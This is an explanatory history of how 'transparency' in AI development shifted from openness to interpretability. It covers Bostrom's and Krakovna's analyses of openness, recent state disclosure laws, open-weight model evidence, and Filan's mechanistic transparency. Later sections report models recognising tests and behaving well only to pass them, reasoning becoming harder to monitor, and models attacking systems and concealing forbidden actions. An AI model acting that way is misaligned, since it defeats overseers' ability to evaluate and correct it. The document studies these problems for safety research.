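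Goertzel also had a reason for wanting transparency and open source together that did not depend on anyone understanding the code. In *Transparent AGI* he argued that the choice between open and closed development would affect what kind of AGI people built, though he conceded that any particular AGI might be safer in the hands of a well-chosen group. He thought an open project would attract more varied talent, and that commercial goals would not blind its members to certain risks. One therefore has to compare the danger from malicious users with the danger from mistakes by well-meaning or merely commercial developers.

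Suppose, using invented numbers, that openness carries a 10% risk of disaster from malicious people and a 5% risk from developers' mistakes, while secrecy carries risks of 2% and 20%. Openness is then safer, at roughly 15% against 22%. If the risk of mistakes under secrecy is only 10%, secrecy is safer, at roughly 12%. Goertzel had no figures for these risks and did not claim a "knockout argument". He also accepted that secrecy makes more sense if AGI depends on one simple trick, which a trustworthy group could keep to itself. But he expected AGI to be a complicated system of many parts, whose secrets would leak as employees changed jobs.

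Goertzel and colleagues knew they wanted publication, but they were confused, or at least careless, about what it would achieve. They did not consider, in either the article or the petition, that an AI's code could be public while its workings remained unknown. This affected their priorities too. They wanted money, computing power and people to move from closed projects to open ones, and did not ask for research on understanding trained networks. Someone who followed their advice might have funded OpenCog, which Goertzel had co-founded, and assumed that understanding would follow. The petition is unlikely to have redirected much money, but its text is good evidence that people could treat transparency and open source as one goal.

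Hibbard later qualified his position. In November, Hibbard (2016) called the objection about bad actors "valid" in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, and wanted governments to detect and analyse powerful AI systems as they do weapons. In *We Need AI Transparency*, Hibbard (2019) allowed a possible exception for national security, though not for any system that deals with the public, and proposed that experts examine known systems. He also admitted that transparency could help attackers find weaknesses in AI-based cyber-defences, but thought losing freedom through manipulation was a greater danger.

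### The Asilomar principles

In early 2017 the Future of Life Institute published 23 principles for AI from a conference at Asilomar in California. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, explained why he would not sign them. Two of the principles concerned transparency. One was that people should be able to find out why an AI had caused harm, and the other was that an AI involved in judicial decisions should provide an explanation. Hibbard thought these helpful but "much too narrow". He wanted developers to tell everyone the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, because many of its effects would be too subtle for people to notice.

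He also thought the principles were too vague to rely on. They called for AI to respect human values, but people disagree about values, so without transparency the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles fairly. Another principle gave people control over their data, but they could hardly exercise that control without knowing what AI systems did with the data.

Some people feared that publishing how AI works would help bad actors. Hibbard now replied that algorithms mattered less than data, and he quoted Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu, who had said that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. This argument makes publishing algorithms look less dangerous but also less informative, because the public will learn little about an AI's ability from its algorithms if most of that ability comes from data.

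The two principles that Hibbard found too narrow are more demanding than his own in one respect, because they require an explanation of harm. A developer could publish a neural network's purpose, code, data and weights and still be unable to say why it had harmed someone. Hibbard was more concerned about systems that cause harm nobody notices, so nobody would think to ask for an explanation. He wrote that signing would mean accepting the omission, "and hence I will not sign".

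## Bostrom and Krakovna separate the forms of openness, 2016

While Hibbard and Goertzel were campaigning for transparency and open source together, Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) found that the effect of openness on the safety of advanced AI depends on the kind of openness. The Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* published a version in 2017.

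When Bostrom wrote "openness" without qualification, he meant technical openness: releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. But he noted that the word could also refer to data, safety techniques, capabilities or an organisation's goals. He called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. A vector is an ordered list of numbers. One might, for example, score two labs from 0 to 1 on code, safety techniques and plans:

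lab A = (0.9, 0.2, 0.1)

lab B = (0.1, 0.8, 0.9)

Neither lab is simply more open than the other, and someone who asks both to be "more open" has not said which form of openness they should increase. Even the most open labs of 2016 could have been much more open, for example by installing always-on webcams so that outsiders could follow research discussions and management meetings.

Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, because it would spread useful technology. He was less sure about laws or norms that forced companies to be open. Companies might invest less if rivals could copy their ideas, though researchers would also duplicate less of each other's work. He was mainly interested in the long term, where he judged openness by its effect on the control problem (making AI do what its designers intend) and on what he called the political problem (getting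 those who hold powerful AI to use it for the common good).

### Speed, competition and outside help

Bostrom wrote that openness might affect these problems by speeding up AI development, making the race closer, or bringing in more outsiders.

Whether speed is good depends partly on whom one cares about. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today has a reason to want superintelligence even slightly sooner, if it would greatly extend lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe, and speed has mixed effects on that risk. It leaves less time to solve the control problem, and safety researchers would gain less from a general move to openness than other AI researchers, because they already share much of their work. But superintelligent AI might also prevent other disasters,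 such as nuclear war or those caused by synthetic biology. Bostrom gave this effect little weight, because a bit more openness would change the speed of progress only modestly.

Bostrom gave much more weight to competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. He found this attractive because it makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. It is harder to say who would gain influence instead. Openness favours governments and others who are already rich and powerful if computing power is the bottleneck, but it favours small groups if hardware is plentiful and only an idea is missing.

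Bostrom supported the point about small groups with a simple model in a note. Each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate of r per year, and building the AI takes k ideas. A group of n researchers who work for y years then succeeds with probability

P = (1 − e^(−rny))^k

Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any given idea in time (ry = 0.1). If development is closed and building the AI requires three ideas, a group of ten is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If everyone has shared their ideas and only one is still missing, the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed.

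Openness also lets outsiders help make an AI both safer and more powerful. Bostrom suggested two reasons why safety might gain more from their help. Developers get constant feedback on what their AI can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Safety is also a public good, and outsiders may put relatively more of their effort into it than a company would. An exceptionally conscientious group might do better without outsiders, but Bostrom warned that most groups will believe they are exceptionally conscientious.

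### A safety fix that takes six months

Bostrom's main objection to technical openness was that it could make the race too close for the leader to pause. He imagined a control method that developers can finish only once the rest of the AI works, and that then takes six months to design, install and test. As with Dr Good's tests in Alexander's essay, a careful developer can finish first only if its lead is longer than the delay. If its lead is two months, a less careful rival will have a working AI four months before the control method is ready.

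A larger number of close rivals makes this worse, because only one of them has to be reckless. If each of n rivals would go ahead without safeguards with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10%, the chance is 19% for two rivals and 88% for twenty. Real companies watch one another, so their choices are not independent. But Bostrom also expected a larger group to find it harder to agree on restraint.

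A close race can also rule out safety measures that make an AI less effective. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a narrow lead would lose that lead by using it. A developer with a large lead could use the slower AI for a while and take the time to find a better method, or to get other countries and companies to agree on limits.

The example depends on Bostrom's stated assumption that part of the fix has to wait for the finished system. If researchers could develop control methods in advance that worked on many kinds of AI, even a developer with no lead could be safe. This uncertainty makes sharing safety techniques especially valuable, since every method that is ready beforehand shortens the pause.

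### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Bostrom quoted Musk's view that wide access to AI is the best defence against its misuse, and accepted that openness makes a monopoly less likely. He was much more sceptical of the related hope that if one AI escaped human control, many others of similar ability would contain it.

He replied that having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will act in people's interests. Early modern humans competed with one another, but this did little for other hominid species. The AIs might also share a flaw if developers built them from the same code, which open development makes more likely. Suppose ten AIs each have a 10% chance of escaping control. The chance that all ten escape is one in ten billion if their flaws are unrelated, but 10% if they are copies with the same flaw.

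Interactions between AIs might also cause failures, as happened with fairly simple trading programs in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. If a variety of AIs did help, Bostrom thought it might be better for one developer to make them all, because it could match their abilities. He admitted that they might be more alike than AIs from different developers.

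Bostrom did describe a world in which the hope might come true. AIs with different goals would compete for human customers, as companies do, and none could seize power alone or in a coalition. This would probably require a state strong enough to police the AIs. Without one, he thought, a better comparison might be seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as great powers and humanity as small principalities looking for a protector.

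A world of many independent AI powers faces another danger if attack becomes easier than defence. Bostrom's example was a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and ruinously expensive to guard against. The more people who can make it, the more likely someone is to release it, by accident or on purpose. He therefore worried that openness would reduce the chance of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can solve global problems.

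These are good reasons not to rely on a balance of power, but they do not show that openness worsens the control problem by multiplying AIs. Bostrom called the net effect of having more AIs unclear. His main argument against technical openness is that it removes the option to pause.

### A verdict for each form of openness

Because a project can be open about some things and closed about others, Bostrom gave a separate long-term verdict on each.

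| What the project reveals | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and source code | Risky close to advanced AI, less costly early on | Makes the race closer and leaves less room to pause |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if it gives away little else | Helps every developer and lets outsiders contribute |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Helps society prepare, but may make the race worse |
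| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome | Favours projects with widely shared goals and builds trust |

The last two kinds of information are both strategic, but Bostrom judged them differently. A lab that reveals that its board must approve every release gives its rivals little reason to hurry, but they might hurry if it reveals that it is a year from superintelligence. Bostrom cited the 2013 race model on this point in a note. He also considered telling only some audiences about capabilities. Technocrats might prefer to confine the discussion to experts, while supporters of direct democracy would object that the question is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

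Whether a lab should publish its science and code depends on how far off advanced AI is. If it is far off, anything a lab publishes today will probably have spread by the time the race is close, so publishing it does little harm. A lab could publish freely now and stop later, which is roughly the policy Sutskever had recommended to Musk in January 2016.

Bostrom pointed out that a lab that keeps the option of closing loses one of the main benefits of being open. Rivals have less reason to sacrifice safety in order to win if they are sure that they will share in the rewards whoever wins, but a policy that the lab can reverse doesn't give them that assurance. OpenAI's history supports this: it published most of its early research, but this gave outsiders no control over its later models. Bostrom added that it may be easier to open a closed project than to close an open one, which is a reason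 to start closed.

### Internals and trained weights

Bostrom used the word "transparency" only once, in the note on the 2013 race model, where it means openness about capabilities. He did not discuss internal transparency, meaning whether a developer can tell how its own AI works, so he didn't confuse it with development openness. But a reader who knew only his paper could miss that internal transparency was an option.

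Interpretability would have fitted easily into Bostrom's argument. Methods for interpreting models are safety techniques, so his verdict implies that labs should share them. A developer that paused for six months might well use much of that time trying to find out what its AI had learned. Better interpretability would then shorten the pause, so a developer with a smaller lead could still pause.

The paper also omits trained weights, which matter more now than they did in 2016, although it covers code, data and scientific ideas. Bostrom expected computing power and data to separate developers who had the same code. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away much of what its computing power and data produced. The recipients still need computers to run the model, and they can't learn how to train a better one from the weights alone. Bostrom's conclusion about code therefore doesn't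 automatically apply to open-weights releases, which give many people an existing capability but may do less than published research to help a rival take the lead.

### Krakovna's compromise

In August, Victoria Krakovna (2016), who had objected to the transparency petition in March, built on Bostrom's paper in *Clopen AI*. She argued that complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed "really bad", and she wanted AI projects to be open in some respects and closed in others. The title comes from the mathematical term for a set that is both open and closed.

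Krakovna divided information about AI development into technical information, such as papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts, timelines and who sits on an ethics board. She reported Bostrom as arguing that openness about strategic information is probably beneficial in both the short and the long term, while openness about technical information helps at first but may later intensify the AI race.

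Krakovna's summary is clearer than Bostrom's paper but a little too simple. She counted forecasts and timelines as strategic, while Bostrom's verdict on openness about expected progress was mixed. Someone using only her two categories might advise a lab to announce how close it was to a breakthrough, the kind of disclosure that worried Bostrom.

Krakovna looked more closely at technical information. She thought papers and data were more useful to other researchers than code, and less dangerous because it is hard to reconstruct a program from them. A neural network's results depend on many settings that its developers tune by trial and error. This difficulty gives real but temporary protection, as two Brown researchers later showed by rebuilding GPT-2.

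Krakovna thought that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, because anyone with enough computing power could run the AGI, and it might copy itself across the internet. But she considered it impractical to release no code, because researchers want recognition and need to check one another's results. She suggested that developers publish the code for the objective function and withhold the optimiser's, so that the public could check whether the AI's objective represented society's values.

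Krakovna acknowledged that outsiders would find it hard to verify what a company was sharing or to enforce a rule about it, so she proposed that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines.

### What a published objective would reveal

An objective function is the formula that scores a model during training, and an optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights to improve the score. A published objective would show what the developer rewarded, but not necessarily what the trained network pursues, as in the earlier example of a shopping assistant trained to make sales.

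Imagine a robot that a developer trains to find its way out of mazes. It heads for the place with the highest value of

w₁ × exit + w₂ × green door

where "exit" is 1 if the place is the exit and 0 otherwise, and "green door" works the same way. The published objective is the share of mazes in which the robot reaches the exit. But in every training maze the exit has a green door, and no other place does. The two inputs are therefore always equal, and a robot with the weights (1, 0) gets the same perfect score as one with the weights (0, 1). Training could produce either. In a building where the exit is white and a cupboard has a green door, the first robot leaves and the second goes to the cupboard. Someone who had read only the objective would expect both to leave.

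In this example, a glance at the weights is enough to answer the question. In a large network, someone would have to decipher the weights or test the network in situations where the possible goals conflict. The training data would also help, because a careful reader might notice that every exit was green. Krakovna was fairly relaxed about sharing data, so her wider position is stronger than the proposal about objectives alone.

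Language models raise another difficulty. In the main stage of training, the objective is roughly to minimise

−log(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

averaged over a vast amount of text. This formula contains nothing about values, and a developer could use it to train a helpful model or a hateful one. In later stages, developers often reward answers that people prefer, and they may train a second neural network to predict those preferences. The objective then includes a network whose own workings are unclear, and publishing its code would tell the public very little.

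The proposal works better for a program that uses a written objective whenever it acts, such as a traditional chess program that scores positions with a formula. For a trained network, the objective counts as technical information by Krakovna's definition, but it is useful to the public mainly as strategic information, because it shows what the developer wants.

### Transparency laws in California and New York

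Two American states have since written much of this distinction into law. California passed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

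These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, when they use outside evaluators, and how they govern themselves. With each new model, they must also publish a "transparency report" that includes the model's intended uses and summaries of their risk assessments. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain each removal as far as they safely can.

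All of this is strategic openness, except the intended uses, which give the public a little transparency of use. The disclosure rules don't require developers to publish code, weights or an objective function, or to explain how a model produces its outputs, so a company can comply fully with a law that has "transparency" in its name even if nobody understands its model and no outsider can inspect it. The rules also treat secrecy about weights as a safety measure, because large developers have to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

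The law also sends different information to different audiences, an approach Bostrom had considered for information about capabilities. The public gets the frameworks and reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services confidentially receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These are exempt from public-records requests. This is a sensible response to the race problem, since some of the information may concern unreleased models.

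The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's list in a section headed "Transparency requirements". Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and large ones must also tell the state who owns them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

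Legislators in both states sorted information much as Bostrom and Krakovna had, but this doesn't prove that disclosure makes AI safer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the California law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government gets the power to check their claims. Bostrom had said little about checking, although openness about goals builds trust only if people can believe what a company discloses.

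California's AI safety law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, which was its first serious test, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury, or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An AI could break into another organisation's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

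California may now go beyond disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom's office proposes state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and a power to order an emergency shutdown in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Bostrom feared that a close race would remove the option of stopping. A shutdown power could partly restore it, because a state can make several developers stop at once without any losing its place to another. But California could not stop a foreign developer or recall weights that people had already downloaded.

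### The evidence on open weights

Closed developers have only a small lead over models that anyone can download, according to recent measurements. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago the best closed models had reached the scores of today's open ones. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the lead in Bostrom's example. If the leading closed developer had stopped for six months and Moonshot had kept up its pace, an open model would have caught up about halfway through the pause. Amazon would have caught up just before the end. The real lead could be longer if the leader has a better unreleased model, or shorter if another closed developer is closer behind than Moonshot. But the estimate suggests Bostrom was right to worry about a fix that takes six months.

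It is less clear that openness caused the problem. The leading American developers keep their weights secret, and their lead is still short. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who claimed only that openness would make a race closer. But it does show that a developer cannot count on keeping its weights secret to give it a six-month lead.

The gap is not clearly closing either. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026; an earlier estimate of its was three months. In cybersecurity, however, the gap has narrowed. It was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since fallen to four to seven, according to the British government's AI security institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, got a figure near the top of that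 later range for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

That model has also provided some of the most concrete evidence of danger. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. It worked out which flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. This is a small example of the imbalance between attack and defence that worried Bostrom, since an attacker needs only one working exploit, while the defenders have to update more than 200 million users. But Firefox's makers could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after they publish them.

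A closed model might be able to do the same, but its developer could notice the user and cut off access. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that people can remove the safeguards from an open model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, went further, agreeing with Western cybersecurity agencies that it was no longer possible to limit AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users. "Moot" seems too strong for the debate over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. If open models are four to seven months behind, holding back a closed model gives defenders several months to find and fix flaws.

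It is harder to tell how much harm open models have done. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were now going into repairs. The wave is evidence about AI and hacking in general, but does not by itself show that open weights made things worse.

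Bostrom described computing power as fairly widely distributed across countries, but Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China. Open weights partly offset this concentration because the most expensive part of the work is finished before anyone downloads the model. They have thus reduced the risk of a monopoly, as Musk hoped in 2015.

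The benefits for safety research fit Bostrom's third route. Outsiders have used open weights to study individual neurons and test new interpretability tools, which they could not have done through a chat window. But AISI tested closed models as well as open ones, so some outside safety work needs only limited access. This supports Bostrom's preference for partial openness, where outsiders can help with safety and supervise a project's plans without receiving everything.

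His worry about shared flaws also looks reasonable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a Biden-era overview that a handful of organisations had made many of the popular open models that others build on. If people don't know what data went into one of these models, they know less about every version based on it.

CSET also observed that a released model "cannot later be closed". This qualifies Bostrom's point about commitment, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, even from people who will misuse them, but can still keep its next model private.

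## Daniel Filan's "mechanistic transparency", 2018

Bostrom and Krakovna had classified what an AI project could reveal to outsiders. In June 2018 Daniel Filan used "transparency" for something that a project need not show outsiders at all. Filan, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published the idea on the AI Alignment Forum, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He had been looking for research that would clearly help people build safe AI and that he could make progress on himself.

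### From weights to pseudocode

Filan wanted tools that produce something like pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the algorithm a trained neural network has learned. Developers would understand the system by reading the outline, without running it. The outline could contain large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", provided each step had its own outline, and so on down to pieces of the network that a person could work out with pen and paper within an hour.

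A very small network might compute

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

where ReLU again sets negative numbers to zero. The last two terms always come to x₂. The first term adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or nothing if it doesn't. The network therefore returns the larger of its two inputs, and its pseudocode is "return max(x₁, x₂)". Someone describing a bigger network could then use "max" as a single step.

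Filan thought that most interpretability work instead explained particular outputs. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 5, the output is 5, and a common way to explain this would be to change each input slightly and see what happens. The output changes with x₂ but not with x₁, so only x₂ seems to matter, which is true for 3 and 5 but false for 7 and 5.

Filan required the pseudocode to be faithful. Replacing every step with its own outline, all the way down, should give back the original network or one very close to it. If it was only close, he thought developers should deploy the reconstructed network, because that was the one they understood. The steps also had to make sense to people. One could cut a 256-layer image classifier in half and write

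output = f₂(f₁(input))

This is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. A useful outline would show how the network detects edges, uses them to find textures and floppy ears, and combines these to classify the picture.

His evidence that such outlines exist was indirect. Researchers could often remove many of a network's connections, or store its weights less precisely, without losing much performance, which suggested that the important structure was simpler than the full list of weights. He also expected the method to work for systems that act. He couldn't easily say how he recognised a laptop, but he could explain how he played Tetris if he took the shapes of the pieces as given.

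The pseudocode would show developers the algorithm the system had learned. They could search it for a routine that deceives humans, and correct the fault without first building a test environment secure enough to contain the system. Mechanistic transparency is a very demanding form of internal transparency.

Wei Dai, who had written a widely used cryptography library, doubted that mechanistic transparency would work. He had once rewritten part of the library because he couldn't find a bug in code based on someone else's, and the new version was easier to understand but slower. He guessed that the pseudocode of a human-level AI would be "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", with too many interacting parts for any team to follow, and that training an AI to be both capable and understandable might be impossible. Filan hoped to find a fairly simple quantity that developers could reward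 during training to make networks easier to understand.

### A filter before deployment

In 2020 Filan made this research part of what he called an "analytic perspective" on AI safety. Unlike most researchers he knew of, he had no plan for building safe AI. He wanted people to understand whatever systems others built, and to use that understanding as a "filter" to stop dangerous ones from reaching the world. He thought developers should be able to tell before deployment whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try to.

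Testing alone could not show whether a system would always behave well, because the real world contains situations that nobody can simulate. Filan's example was RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody in 2020 could find its factors. No test in 2020 could have included those factors, so a system could behave well throughout training and then change its behaviour when it first saw them.

A reader asked why developers needed the whole algorithm, when they could ask for the reasons behind particular decisions. The reader imagined two explanations of a chess move. A person's explanation is that moving the queen forward was meant to be aggressive, while a program's is that it compared 918,912 moves and countermoves by a scoring rule. Filan answered that the person's explanation is better for finding mistakes about chess, but the program's is better for finding mistakes in how the program thinks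 and is more likely to hold on other boards. The reader mainly worried that unusual inputs would make an AI deceptive, and thought that explanations of single decisions could catch this as it happened. Filan thought that would be too late, because the system would already be in use.

He also said that the methods used to make a network transparent and to interpret the result should not be machine learning systems, unless people had already made those systems transparent and verified them. Otherwise, developers who used one network to certify another would still need to establish that the first was reliable.

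Even perfect pseudocode would not help people who didn't know what to look for. Filan therefore wanted a theory of agents, like the work MIRI did, with definitions that people could apply before running a system. Under one existing definition, something was an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour was to assume that it pursued a goal. Inspectors could not use that definition before the system ran, because there would not yet be any behaviour to predict.

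Filan's filter only had to inform developers, because he assumed that they would not knowingly release a catastrophic system. He was less concerned with groups that behaved badly on purpose. In his petition, Hibbard assumed nearly the opposite, that the public needed protection from developers. Filan agreed that everyone affected should be able to understand these systems, but he didn't know how to achieve that without first making the systems transparent to their developers.

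### What understanding would cost

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, replied at length. He wanted more people to analyse neural networks, but he found it implausible that developers would understand a dangerous system mechanistically, notice the danger and hold it back. His main reason was cost. At OpenAI, Chris Olah and colleagues had spent years studying one image classifier. Shah put the work at about ten person-years at $250,000 each, and the cost of training such a classifier at about $50:

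$2,500,000 ÷ $50 = 50,000

Filan acknowledged that a fairer comparison would add researchers' time, trials of different settings and data collection to the cost of training. He roughly guessed that these might reduce the ratio of understanding costs to training costs by factors of 2, 2 and 10, still leaving understanding 1,250 times as expensive as training.

Filan thought the first project of its kind was a poor guide, because later teams would know what to look for. He also questioned Shah's view that the burden would get heavier as models grew. Research on language models had found that their error falls roughly as C^(−0.05) when only computing cost C limits them, and as N^(−0.08) when only the number of parameters N does. If one may equate the two, which Filan admitted was not obvious, then

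C ∝ N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6

Ten times as many parameters would then make training about 40 times as expensive. If the cost of understanding grows in proportion to N, it increases only tenfold, so its share of the total cost falls. If it grows with the square of N, it increases 100-fold and its share rises. Shah accepted the estimate for training but doubted that the cost of understanding would grow more slowly.

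Neither had data on this, but proportional growth alone would hardly have made Filan's plan workable. Starting from a ratio of 50,000, the two costs would be equal only in a network nearly 70 million times larger. His argument depended mostly on later teams working much faster than Olah's.

Shah and Filan also argued about laptops. Despite his long training in computer science, Shah did not understand at this level how a laptop works, even though engineers design laptops to be understandable. Filan replied that laptop manufacturers understand their machines well enough. Different people can understand different subsystems, and nobody has to understand the whole machine. Another reader added that engineers had built up their knowledge of laptops part by part over many years, and that people might do the same with neural networks.

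This answers Shah's example well but doesn't resolve the worry behind it. A laptop has design legibility because people made it from parts they understood. Shah agreed that developers could understand an AI this way if they trained small modules, understood each one and built larger modules from them, but he expected such an AI to be much less competitive. If they trained the whole network at once, as Filan seemed to intend, they would be more like people examining the first laptop ever seen, after it "fell out of the sky". Understanding the network piece by piece might still be enough, but they would first have to identify the pieces.

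Shah concluded that detecting whether an arbitrary network is dangerous is so hard that researchers should try to solve an easier problem, such as training systems so that dangerous ones don't arise. One such method is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and further training corrects the faults. Filan replied that the searcher would need to see a good deal of the model's workings to find the rare input that mattered. He thought "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, would also require this kind of insight, since each debater would need to know when the other was lying. For a similar argument, he cited Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, whom Shah had also quoted.

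If Filan was right, better training would not remove the need for inspection. Shah suggested more modest uses for it, such as checking small models for forbidden kinds of reasoning, or proving to other researchers that a particular model was deceptive. Filan thought these made sense. They mainly disagreed about whether a complete inspection of the most powerful systems was feasible.

### Four reasons to want the same thing

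In 2021 a writer on LessWrong gave four reasons for research on transparency, again meaning the study of a model's internals:

- Knowing how current networks work could improve forecasts of AGI, for example by showing whether a model trained only to predict text could ever get there.
- It seemed necessary for catching misbehaviour that appears only in situations unlike those in training.
- Complete transparency would give developers a second chance. They might discover that an AI meant to run a paperclip factory had learned how to make biological weapons, and decide not to switch it on.
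- Even if AI turned out to be safe by default, transparency could help make it more capable and robust.

These reasons call for different amounts of transparency, so people who agreed on what the word meant could still disagree about how much they needed. A forecaster can learn something from one well-understood circuit, but a developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe needs a nearly complete account, because any part left unexplained could be dangerous. Shah agreed with the two reasons about misbehaviour, but would have tried to improve forecasts by other means. Another reader doubted that even complete knowledge of a network's contents would be enough, because a competent system could think of a catastrophic plan after its release.

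### How "interpretability" took over

In 2016 Lipton treated transparency as one part of interpretability, but safety researchers used the two words loosely. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post that describes Filan's approach, kept his term, "transparency". In 2020 Filan told a reader that "interpretable" had very little specific meaning.

By February 2023 Filan was using the term "mechanistic interpretability" instead of "mechanistic transparency". On his podcast, AXRP (2023), he used it for the plan to learn about a model's cognition before deciding whether to release it. A month earlier he had added a note to his 2018 post, apologising for not having mentioned that conversations with Olah had probably influenced it. They had discussed how "mechanistic" interpretability differs from the standard kind, so Filan probably got the word "mechanistic" from Olah.

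Bereska and Gavves write that mechanistic interpretability aims to specify a network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode, which is almost the same aim Filan had set for mechanistic transparency. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described interpretability to general readers as understanding the inner workings of AI systems.

The change seems to have happened through habit, as more people joined the research and adopted the name its leading teams used. "Transparency" could then be used for what companies disclose, which is mostly what the word means in the Californian and New York laws. But "mechanistic interpretability" has also become ambiguous, since some researchers use it for almost any work on a model's internals. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their new approach is not really mechanistic interpretability, and that the label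 doesn't matter.

### The aim of full understanding in 2026

Two leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, no longer make full understanding their main goal, but they do inspect models for safety much as Filan had hoped. Smith and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction, v, that corresponded to awareness of being tested. They then subtracted it while the model worked:

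h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original activations and α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The team found a problem that ordinary tests had missed, without anything like pseudocode. This supports Shah's view that complete understanding was too much to aim for. But a partial method is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate may not be 8%, and a result of 0% would not have shown that the model was safe.

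Lindsey attributes Anthropic's change of priorities to the current needs of safety work. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Anthropic now monitors models with tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

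A natural language autoencoder would fail Filan's 2020 test because it is made of trained copies of the model under inspection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents equipped with one were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but weaker evidence that it would expose a fault shared by the model and its copies.

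Some researchers think the field gave up on full understanding too early. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returns to InceptionV1, the image classifier whose study Shah had used for his estimate. Cammarata and Olah had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer when they worked on it together. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Filan may therefore have been right that a simple change in training can make a network clearer, though engineers had made these improvements only to help networks learn.

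Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron can fire in a positive or a negative direction) have one main job, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as a single job. The work has attracted both attention and doubt. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata now works.

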